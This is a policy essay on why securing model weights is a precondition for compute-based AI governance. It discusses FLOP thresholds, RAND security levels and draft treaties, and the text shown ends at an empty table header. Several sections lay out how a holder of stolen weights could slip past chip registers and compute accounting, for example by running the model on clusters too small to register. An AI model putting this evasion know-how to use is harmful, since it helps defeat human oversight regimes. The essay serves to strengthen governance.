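# Model weight security as a precondition of AI governance based on computing power

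## What do compute-based rules control, and what are model weights?

Compute-based governance means controlling artificial intelligence through the chips, data centres and amounts of computation that go into it. A few such rules are law, including some in the European Union's AI Act. Many more are proposals, and the most ambitious are treaties under which rival states would limit how large a model anyone may train. These rules focus on computing power because training a very capable model has so far required enormous computation on scarce hardware, and a government that can monitor the hardware can hope to anticipate the training.

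Training a model produces a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with a copy of this file and suitable hardware can run the model without having paid for the training.

### One model, from training run to file

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words, about four tokens to every three English words) and calculates which token is likely to come next. Most of this calculation consists of multiplying numbers that represent the text by numbers stored in the model, which are called weights or parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which a Chinese company released in April 2026, is a convenient example because the company published both the weights and an account of how it produced them. The model has 1.6 trillion weights (DeepSeek, 2026), but it uses only 49 billion to process any one token because it sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks and leaves the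 rest idle.

The weights start out as random numbers. In training, a program has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. DeepSeek repeated this over 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words. The whole computation is called the training run, and this first and usually largest stage is called pre-training.

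Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP for every active weight and every token of training text. For V4-Pro that gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹ weights) × (33 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule gives little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it omits some of the computation needed to process long texts and covers only pre-training.

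Post-training is further training of an existing model, and it usually takes far less computation than pre-training. DeepSeek made separate specialist versions of its model for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist learned first from good examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The company then trained one final model to imitate all the specialists. Much of the behaviour that users would recognise as an assistant's comes from post-training, which needs the file of pre-trained weights as its starting point and changes those weights.

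Inference means running the finished model to produce output, without changing its weights. As a rule of thumb, it takes two FLOP per active weight per token, or roughly 10¹¹ FLOP for each token that V4-Pro generates. By these estimates, the pre-training run used as much computation as generating about 99 trillion tokens.

*DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the file as 865 gigabytes, which would fit on a one-terabyte drive of the kind sold for home computers. That is about half a byte per weight, which fits with DeepSeek's use of a four-bit format for most of them. An updated version in August was 893 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*). The smallest set-up in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a deployment guide from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, runs the August version on a single server with eight chips.

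Training takes far more computing power. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, quotes the developers' own report that training DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier and smaller model, took 2.788 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800. Eight such chips would need about 40 years to do that much work, and finishing in two months would take some 1,900. V3's training run was small by industry standards. It comes to about 320 chip-years, while *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of thousands of chip-years for OpenAI's GPT-4. The report also cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and the largest training runs have grown since.

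DeepSeek gives its weights away, so nobody has any reason to steal them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they or a partner control, and sell access to the output. Weight theft means copying weights without the owner's permission, either by breaking in from outside or through an insider. RAND singles out the weights for protection because they are the product of all the expensive computation, data and engineering that go into a model. It also counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

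### Why the rules count chips

A government that wants to slow or supervise AI development could in principle act on data, algorithms or computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the usual case for acting on computing power. Computing power is detectable, because a large training run needs a physical site that draws a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a state can stop the sale of chips. It is quantifiable, because FLOP can be added up and compared with a limit, and the total is a rough guide to what the resulting model can do.

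The other inputs lack these properties to varying degrees. Developers collect much of their training data from the public internet. Algorithms are even harder to regulate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the techniques behind better models exist in code, documents and researchers' heads, and how one conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

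The chips also depend on very few companies. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print their finest features. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict exports to China of the chips and the equipment for making them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips along this supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. One reason is that a narrow chain is easier to monitor. Another is that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. An inspector who looks only for giant facilities would miss a group of modest buildings, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, that might together do the work of one very large one.

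FLOP are nevertheless an imperfect measure, and the error grows with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about an eighth of that two years later. Meanwhile, the computation used in the largest runs has doubled roughly every six months, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. A fixed FLOP limit therefore covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable, and it permits smaller runs that produce what once only the largest runs could. Supporters of such limits mostly accept this and ask for regular revision.

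### The forms the rules take

Training thresholds impose duties on developers when a training run uses more than a stated number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The rule of thumb above puts V4-Pro's pre-training about three per cent below that threshold, but the rule's error is much larger than this gap. An American executive order of October 2023 also required developers to report large training runs, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025.

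Chip registers record who owns which AI chips and where the chips are. In the simplest version, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed.

Compute accounting goes further by checking what the chips have been used for. The operator of a data centre keeps a log of its workloads, a verifier checks the log, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 90 per cent of them, 720,000 are left unexplained. That is only about a quarter of what DeepSeek-V3 needed, but four months of such gaps would be enough for a training run of that size, so the total of unexplained hours has to stay low over long periods and across sites,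 as well as each day.

Pauses stop training runs above a certain size, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Ansari describes one proposal, a "Global Compute Pause Button", in which chips would be built to stop working once they reach a permitted number of FLOP.

Proposed treaties would bind states to these kinds of limits and let each side check the other's compliance. Several are based on nuclear arms control, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

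Little of this exists yet. Ansari finds that the EU, American and British arrangements all rely on self-reported figures from developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they survey would first need years of research, but they think physical inspection could often substitute for missing technology. Their main example is a limit on pre-training, though they acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference.

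### Five levels of protection

Discussions of how well developers guard their weights mostly use a scale from the 2024 RAND report. Its researchers sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill. They then drew on interviews with about thirty specialists, from AI companies, government and the security industry, to judge which methods of theft each group could carry out. Each security level (SL) takes its definition from the strongest group that it should stop:

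- A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who send out untargeted attacks in bulk.
- SL2 adds most attempts by professional but opportunistic attackers, who put only moderate effort into any one target.
- At SL3 the system can probably also stop crime syndicates and insiders, a disgruntled employee for example.
- SL4 is meant to hold against most routine operations by the leading state agencies, of a kind that the most capable countries can mount more than a hundred times a year.
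- SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable of those agencies give top priority.

The report says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker in question, but it makes a weaker claim for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the attacker's operations. Each level includes the ones below it. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the scale but called its levels weight security levels, to distinguish it from a parallel scale they created for algorithms.

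The scale does not specify which level a given model needs, which depends on who is likely to steal it. An owner who worries about commercial rivals might reasonably stop at SL3. A treaty between major powers would call for SL4 or SL5, because the most likely thief is then a state's intelligence service, whether or not that state has joined the treaty.

Thresholds, registers, accounts and pauses all deal with how developers make models, whereas theft moves an existing model. How far can rules about chips and training runs work if the weights are not secure at roughly those two highest levels, and could an agreement require and verify that security?

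## How would a stolen model escape rules that count chips and training runs?

Compute accounting rests on a comparison of two numbers. One is the most computation that a set of chips could have done in the hours that nobody has verified. The other is the size of the smallest training run that the rules forbid. The operator of a data centre passes the check if

unverified chip-hours × 3,600 × speed × utilisation < training threshold.

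Scher and Thiergart describe the operator's case in roughly this way. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a paper on building verification into AI hardware, instead has the developer prove what each of its workloads was, and then prove that their total FLOP add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

The factor of 3,600 converts the unverified chip-hours into chip-seconds. Speed is one chip's maximum FLOP per second, which depends on how precise the numbers are. An NVIDIA H100 can do about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with FP8, an 8-bit format. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a real workload achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

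Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 chips, the verifier confirmed 90 per cent of a month's chip-hours and left 720,000 unverified. If the chips are H100s running in FP8 at 50 per cent utilisation, each chip-hour yields about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The unverified hours could then have held 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the site fails. But real training runs can be much less efficient. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for each of its 2.788 million chip-hours, on chips of about the same speed. At that rate, the same unverified hours come to 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the site just passes.

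Utilisation is therefore uncertain, and a verifier who distrusts the operator has to assume it is high. At the higher rate, the verifier would need to confirm about 96 per cent of the chip-hours in a month, or about 99.7 per cent of those in a year.

Logs that nobody has falsified can also show more computation than a training run should need, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run that needed 10²⁵ FLOP on paper may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. The extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is five times the threshold assumed here, and the verifier has to decide whether to believe that all of it was repetition.

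One solution is to show that the chips could not have joined a large training run, whatever the logs contain. When many groups of chips train one model together, they constantly exchange updates to all its weights, whereas a group that only runs a model passes text in and out. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, Scher and Thiergart calculate that groups of 128 chips need 131 gigabytes per second for training and 85 kilobytes per second for inference. When they allow for newer training methods that require less communication, the ratio of training to inference traffic falls from about 1.5 million to roughly 150. A limit on the links between groups could still block large-scale training while permitting inference.

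### The premise that theft removes

Passing the check establishes something about chips. To conclude anything about who has which model takes a longer argument:

1. The verifiers know of every large chip cluster.
2. No unverified use of chips, inside those clusters or outside them, is large enough for a forbidden training run.
3. A party can obtain a dangerous model only by carrying out such a run.
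4. Therefore no party has obtained a dangerous model since the accounting began.

Much of the technical work on verification addresses the first two premises. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break verification into separate claims, including that nobody has undeclared large clusters and that nobody makes undeclared large-scale use of declared ones. They chose the claims so that, if all of them hold, every large-scale use of AI chips must have complied with the rules. Because small violations under several claims could add up to a large one, they suggest a stricter limit for each claim, perhaps half the overall limit.

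That deduction covers only how chips are used. Baker and colleagues count chips partly because stored data takes up so little space that tracking it would be very intrusive. A model's weights are stored data, so the count leaves them out for the same reason. Only the premise about how a party obtains a model connects the chip count to the weights.

Suppose that one state trains a powerful model, either with approval or before the agreement, and another state gets a copy of the file. Every cluster in the second state is still on the register. Copying a file is not training, so the state's training count and unverified chip-hours stay the same, as do both sides of the inequality. The inspectors have made no mistake, but the second state has the model. The conclusion fails because it depends on the premise that a party can obtain a dangerous model only by training one, which is no longer true.

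*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) examines how several parties could train a model together without any of them holding all of it. It uses an "excludability ratio", which is the computation an attacker needs to get the model divided by the computation needed to train it from scratch. The ratio is zero for an attacker who obtains all the trained weights. It can lie between zero and one for an attacker who has only some of the weights and must train the rest. Regulators can infer who has dangerous models from counts of chips and training runs only while the ratio stays close to one.

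A narrower conclusion still holds after a theft. If the first two premises hold, and if only large training runs can produce dangerous models, then nobody has created a new dangerous model, though an existing one has spread. An agreement meant only to stop the creation of more capable systems might still serve its purpose for a time, but one meant to keep rivals level could not.

The argument can also fail without theft. A developer may publish its weights, which has the same effect on the count, or better algorithms may bring a dangerous training run below the threshold. Rahman argues that the premise about unverified use can fail too, because methods of training across many small sites have improved. Theft differs from these cases because the owner wanted to keep the weights, so better protection might have prevented the loss.

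### Sixteen chips under a draft treaty

The numbers in one proposal show how wide the gap is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation.

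Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The limit for post-training is 10²³ FLOP, and any further training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a cluster of that size or smaller may stay outside the system.

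Scher and colleagues set the line at 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size would take to train a model. They assume FP8 and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The table's times for 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are their results, and the other two times follow from the same assumptions. The size of the Llama training run comes from Rahman.

| What the 16 chips do | Training computation | Time needed |
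|---|---|---|
| Train up to the point where monitoring begins | 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days |
| Post-train an existing model up to the ceiling | 10²³ FLOP | 73 days |
| Train up to the ban | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| Train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 76 years |
| Run Llama 3.1 405B from a copy of its weights | none | ready once loaded |

The line, then, limits training roughly as intended, at least for a single cluster. The owner of 16 unregistered chips can do a week of small-scale training unsupervised, but needs two years to reach the size of a prohibited run.

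The number of chips needed to run a model depends mainly on memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights at once. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 have 1,280. A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the text being processed. The 865-gigabyte file of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also fit. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that some of the best models of the time needed only about ten chips.

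Sixteen chips are also fast enough to be useful. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's measurements of Llama 3.1 405B, which generated about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips. That is 86 million tokens a day, or about 65 million words. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, but a stolen model of the same size and design would run at the same speed.

By the rule of thumb for inference, a year of such output takes about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the draft's threshold for monitoring training. None of this computation counts towards the threshold, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and inference does not change them.

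Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower threshold, but eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, still enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits per weight. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily locate sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Clusters just large enough to run a copied model are therefore well within the range where the register is least reliable.

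Rules that count chips in H100-equivalents can miss hardware able to run a stolen model, partly because the unit measures speed. Memory determines how large a model will fit. Rahman recommends basing registration on memory as well as speed. He is concerned with training spread over many sites, but a memory limit would also affect who can run large models unobserved. Scher and Thiergart describe another option, in which an operator shows that its chips are in groups of perhaps four, with slow links between groups, so that none can run a very large model efficiently. This would also stop lawful users from running large models on those chips.

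### What the holder still lacks

Compute rules still constrain someone with a stolen model, first by limiting the scale at which they can run it. If one conversation or automated task uses 20 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens per second will support about fifty at once. Serving a large population or replacing thousands of skilled workers would take far more chips, which the MIRI draft requires to be in monitored facilities.

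Whether the monitors would object to someone running a stolen model depends on what they check. Under the MIRI draft, they would check chip use to rule out prohibited activities, of which large-scale training is the main example. The commentary lists running old models as a permitted activity, and a stolen model that predates the agreement would qualify. Baker and colleagues would go further by requiring large operators to declare the models they run as well as the ones they train, through technology that keeps the weights confidential. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes receipts for inference, which could confirm that a verifier has already checked the training of the model in use. Under rules like these, anyone running a stolen model on thousands of chips would have difficulty explaining it, because they could not point to a training run of their own that had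 produced it.

Rules that count chips protect less against a stolen model when it is deployed on a smaller scale. Baker and colleagues study only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they acknowledge that a frontier model may not need to run at that scale to be dangerous. Of the six kinds of verification they describe, they think two might work for small deployments: security features built into the chips, and devices that record the data passing between chips. Much of that technology is unbuilt or untested. The main question is how much harm a strong model could do on a few dozen chips, and it can't be answered by calculating computing power alone. An attacker who wants advice on one weapon needs little output, but a state that wants to automate its research laboratories needs a great deal.

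The holder also cannot train the model's successor. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 16 chips about 200 years, and a cluster that could finish it in months would have to be accounted for. Adapting the stolen model is much easier. Sixteen chips can perform 10²² FLOP in a week without any duty to report, and they reach the ceiling of 10²³ in 73 days. That ceiling is about one per cent of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is enough to change how a model behaves but far too little to train a new one.

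Scher and colleagues already accept this situation for published models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them are or will be freely available. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using such models, but feasible to stop large modifications. The theft of a model no more capable than these would therefore add little to the danger. The problem starts with a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running. In that case, they write, controls would have to cover inference as well as training, and would be more invasive. They judged that the models that existed in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but they expected monitoring to become harder the longer capabilities advanced.

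The holder of a stolen model could further weaken the rules by using it for AI research. If the model helps find more efficient training methods, the holder can use inference, which the rules do not count, to reduce the computation a later training run needs. Better algorithms already reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability every year, and faster research would bring a dangerous training run below the threshold sooner. However, the stolen model loses its advantage as its original owner trains better ones, unless a pause stops the owner from doing so.

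An agreement might try to make up for weak security by regulating inference directly. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. One reason, Scher and Thiergart explain, is that monitors would have to know about every copy and watch them all. They see promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. Because this approach depends on strong security, it would not make up for weak security.

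## Do treaty and verification proposals say how secure the weights must be?

Scher and Thiergart give their plainest warning about weight security in an appendix, which lists six mechanisms that governments would have to start building long before an agreement required them. These include tamper-proof monitoring hardware and a data centre that rival states both trust. The last is strong security for model weights, and its heading includes the words "this may be the only chance to monitor inference".

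Some other authors treat theft mainly as a danger that inspections create, and one group has drafted a treaty that would let states guard their weights badly. How much a proposal needs secure weights depends on what it is meant to verify, because only some checks still work after a theft.

### Keeping track of every copy

Most of the report by Scher and Thiergart covers three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of a model evaluation are genuine. Stealing a model's weights would not stop any of these checks from working. The first two concern chips. For the third, a verifier can compare hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the weights and code, to confirm that a developer has deployed the same model it submitted for testing. A stolen copy would have the same fingerprint, but nobody would check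 it because the thief has not declared the model to anyone.

Secure weights become essential once an agreement has rules about inference, such as a ban on using a certain model to design weapons or a requirement that a filter screen every answer. To verify such a rule, monitors have to account for every running copy of the model. If even one copy is undeclared, they cannot verify the rule, however well they oversee the others.

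Scher and Thiergart consider several ways of accounting for the copies:

- The developer keeps the weights inside the data centre where it trained them, or in a small number of monitored sites. They rate this as moderately feasible, with one to five years of work.
- The developer encrypts the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. This works only if the chips themselves resist tampering, which they doubt.
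- A small part of the model, perhaps one of its many layers, runs only in a monitored data centre, while the rest can run anywhere. Nobody could then produce output without contacting the centre. They call the idea speculative, partly because users would have to be unable to reproduce the missing part.
- Nearly all AI chips carry controls that can refuse to run an unapproved model. They estimate two to six years for this, and think it probably infeasible for any model that can run on consumer hardware.

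They prefer to keep the weights in a few places, which they think would be straightforward apart from the security. The earlier work they cite on this idea includes a study by Harack and colleagues that was unpublished at the time.

RAND's levels measure security against attackers who act against the owner's wishes, but a treaty partner also has reason to suspect the owner. A government could copy the weights out of its own data centre and run them at a secret site without oversight. Scher and Thiergart therefore count the country that operates the data centre among the insiders whom the security must stop. They add that another party must be able to confirm that the security works, probably by monitoring it continuously and perhaps by collaborating on it. A developer could reach SL5 against foreign spies and still not meet these requirements, because its own government could order it to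 copy the weights.

One report on verification methods calls for security that holds against the most capable states, which corresponds roughly to SL5. It lists this among the early tasks because such security could take many years to build. The report surveys methods and does not draft an agreement, so protecting the weights remains a recommendation about what to start now.

Weight security matters more in a scenario they mention briefly at the beginning. If the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security around its weights, an international agreement may be unnecessary, at least for a while. The American government could then regulate the most advanced development by domestic law, without worrying that the same development was happening elsewhere. This requires secure weights from the outset, because a rival that stole the leading model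 would immediately draw level with the United States, and American regulators would have no authority over how the rival used it.

Scher and Thiergart also mention theft as a method of verification. Two states that cannot agree on a secure way to test each other's models could use cruder methods, such as giving inspectors broad access to the code, or stealing the model by cyber espionage and evaluating it at home. In the long run, Scher and Thiergart prefer technical methods that expose less. Still, a state that relied on stealing a rival's models to check them would have little interest in a treaty that made such theft impossible.

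The other parties might notice a stolen model in use, since intelligence services can sometimes infer how capable a country's models are from their effects on its economy or armed forces. Scher and Thiergart expect many states to deploy powerful models in these areas because the benefits are large. But they say two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. A thief would have good reason to choose one of these, since neither requires offering the model to the public.

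### Theft as a risk of verification

Baker and colleagues address the risk that a careless verification system could cause the thefts it should help to prevent. Under their scheme, organisations that use large numbers of AI chips would declare their weights, training data, usage data and code, which are the files a thief would most want. Confidentiality, which they define as protection against unauthorised access, "especially theft", is one of the six criteria by which they judge each mechanism. Developers would make their declarations through technology that reveals little to the verifier beyond whether they have complied.

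This protects the weights from the verifier and from any state that might obtain them through the verifier, but not from a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the developer's own servers. Baker and colleagues give nine examples of rules that their methods could check, including a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities, a halt on models whose risks nobody can manage, and limits on models built for military use. None of the nine is about guarding weights, and Baker and colleagues say that they do not necessarily cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies.

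The boundary makes sense because their methods identify which models, data and code somebody has used, and then test whether these have the required properties. Such a test can show what a model is able to do, but not how many people have a copy, because copying a file does not change it.

In a footnote, Baker and colleagues suggest that some of their mechanisms could also help check compliance with security rules. Features built into chips, and devices that record the traffic between them, could do this within a cluster. Whistleblowers could report whether most employees follow security practices that plainly affect their daily work. An engineer would know, for instance, whether a second person has to approve each access to the weights, but would probably not know that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with a supplier's software. Protection against that sort of attack separates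 SL4 and SL5 from the lower levels.

According to another footnote on containment, a verifier might be able to confirm that a model has stayed on certain chips, and that all its uses are known, if each copy is encrypted and only chips with the right features can decrypt it. The other methods work less well when a model runs on only a few chips. So few people are needed that there may be nobody to blow the whistle, and sensors that measure power consumption could miss it within their margin of error. However, Baker and colleagues think the features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

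They have a stronger reason to care about theft than the scope of their paper suggests, because of what they expect verification to achieve. They argue that as chips and algorithms improve, no agreement can indefinitely stop people from reaching a given level of capability. In their view, an agreement can instead keep the newest models under watch, which gives governments time to understand what these models can do and use them to prepare defences before others catch up.

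A rough calculation shows how much time defenders would lose if a model's weights were stolen. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years. A group with only 1,100 chips would have to wait those two years to train an equivalent model in the same number of months, which gives defenders time to prepare. If the group steals the weights, defenders lose that time. The scheme that Baker and colleagues describe would detect the stolen model only if the group ran it at large scale or used it in a large training run.

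### Whose security a draft treaty regulates

Scher and colleagues wrote the full text of a treaty, and its fifteen articles place most of the security duties on the treaty's own staff. Article IV requires the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the monitoring, to "maintain robust security practices". The body needs them because the same article entitles it to copies of the models whose training it monitors. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a training facility, and Article X requires precautions to protect commercial and state secrets.

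Article XIII comes closest to a rule against one state obtaining another's model. When the Technical Body tests a model, it must keep sensitive information secure, and no state may gain access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. But this covers only what passes through the Technical Body, not weights that a spy copies from a developer's server. No article defines "robust" or specifies which attackers the body's security should stop.

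States' own duties concern chips and research. They must register every cluster above the size limit within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Before transferring any AI chips, they must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until the Technical Body has arranged to certify its destruction.

The rules on research are nearly as demanding. Article IX requires each state to have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, imposes penalties for restricted work, and runs secure infrastructure for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. A state would have to report and contain a researcher's accidental discovery of a much cheaper way to train models, but it would break no specific rule by guarding the weights of its best model badly, and it would not have to tell the other parties if a foreign spy copied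 them.

The treaty's more general clauses offer only a weak argument for a duty to secure weights. Article I forbids states to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and one could argue that leaving weights unguarded permits such an advance. But each state's duty to prevent development applies only within its own borders and jurisdiction, and a foreign thief takes the model outside them. Article XII allows sabotage or military action, as a last resort, against anyone who breaks the treaty in order to develop or deploy superintelligence. A state that only runs a stolen copy of an existing model on permitted chips is not developing or deploying superintelligence. Article X gives whistleblowers wider protection, covering reports of any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, so it would probably protect someone who revealed the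 theft of a sufficiently dangerous model.

The export rules also concentrate on hardware. Scher and colleagues model much of their draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which begins with a promise by nuclear-armed states not to transfer their weapons to anyone. The nearest equivalent in the draft is Article VI, which restricts transfers of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, with a presumption against any transfer to non-members, but does not mention models. In their commentary, they suggest that parties could also stop non-members from renting chips remotely or using models over the internet, but a non-member with its own copy of the weights would not need to do either.

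States that leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and help the others confirm that they will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI. They must give up or disable their large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, but the article does not mention copies of models. A departing state could keep small clusters, and as few as 16 chips can run a very large model, so it is hard to ensure that the state cannot deploy dangerous AI by removing hardware alone.

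Scher and colleagues put their advice on security in the appendices. Among the steps that governments could take today, they list ten suggestions for building capacity, one of which is better security for AI projects to protect against "terrorists or rogue states". They name only third parties as the danger, although the United States and China would lead the treaty and each would have a strong motive to steal from the other. In another appendix, they propose that monitored data centres install physical protection against unauthorised access and the removal of chips. This would also make it harder to enter the building and copy the weights, but it would not stop theft over the network.

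### Stopping before the weights are dangerous

Scher and colleagues set these priorities because, if states stop training before anyone has built a model that is catastrophically dangerous just to run, the theft of an existing model would not be a catastrophe and the parties need not monitor inference. Their plan includes strong controls on proliferation as a possible condition for eventually lifting the restrictions. A state could thus enter the halt with poor security and would need to improve it only in order to resume development.

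The reasoning is coherent, and it makes the need for security depend on when the treaty begins. Scher and colleagues judged the models of August 2025. No such treaty has come into force since, and developers have continued to train larger models. Those models will already exist when a treaty starts, and their weights may be worth stealing even if nobody trains another model.

A model can also become more dangerous after the halt without any forbidden training. In their notes to Article XIII, Scher and colleagues point out that somebody might discover a new way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better on a critical test. Prompting does not count as training, so the limits on FLOP do not apply. The Technical Body is supposed to watch for such discoveries. If it found one, it could recommend restrictions on the copies it knew about, but these would not affect a copy stolen years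 earlier, when the model seemed harmless.

The draft lets limits on training respond to new information much faster than anyone could raise security at every developer. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the Technical Body can change a FLOP threshold immediately, and the change stands for thirty days unless the United States or China vetoes it. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, allow one to five years for confining weights to monitored sites. If the parties to a halt discovered that they had to control inference after all, they would need a level of protection that they should have started building years before.

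Aaron Scher is the first author of both the 2024 report and the 2025 draft, so he and his co-authors probably did not overlook the connection. They may have left security out because their plan does not need to monitor inference if it starts in time. The draft has no clause that would limit the damage if the plan started too late.

Treaties often leave technical matters to later documents, so a standard for weight security could go into an annex. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not contain the details of nuclear inspections, which each country settled separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. However, their draft marks the places where an annex would be necessary, such as the exact definition of an AI chip, the monitoring of training runs and the procedure for destroying hardware, and none of these placeholders is for a security standard. An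 annex also needs an obligation in the main text to elaborate on, and the draft has none for weight security.

### Audits, and checks with a narrower aim

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would apply to development above a compute threshold and require developers to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

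This is a firmer commitment than the advice in the MIRI appendix, because a developer cannot decline the audit. How much it would protect the weights depends on the standard the auditors apply. An auditor who requires only SL3 will pass a company whose weights a foreign intelligence service could steal. The power to pause can give a failed audit consequences, provided the institutes are willing to stop a leading company over a weakness that no thief has yet exploited.

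An audit of this kind can establish whether a developer is well defended against thieves, but Scher and Thiergart are concerned with whether the host government has made a secret copy of the weights. To show that it has not, the auditors would have to be independent of that government and have access to its facilities as well as the company's. A rival state would have little reason to trust an institute that belonged to the government it suspected.

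In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) assess ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Someone who steals a model and runs it in an authorised data centre commits neither violation, so these methods have the same limitation as compute accounting.

Ansari's survey of hardware mechanisms also starts from computing power, but weights lack the properties that he thinks make computing power easy to govern. Storing a copy of the weights does not require a large site, and a state that has lost control of a copy cannot get it back by restricting sales.

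### Stated, but rarely required

These proposals state that they depend on secure weights but do not require that the weights be secured, with the audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose as a partial exception. Scher and Thiergart stated the dependence in 2024, explained the mechanism behind it, and asked for protection against the most capable states. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not reach small deployments, and point to containment as a possible answer.

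Scher and Thiergart's statement also connects weight security only to the monitoring of inference. A treaty meant to keep rivals level needs secure weights even if it limits only training, but a reader interested only in training limits could conclude from the statement that weight security is not their concern.

The table sets out what each text would verify and where it leaves the protection of weights.

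| Text | What it would verify | How theft comes in | Status of weight protection |
|---|---|---|---|
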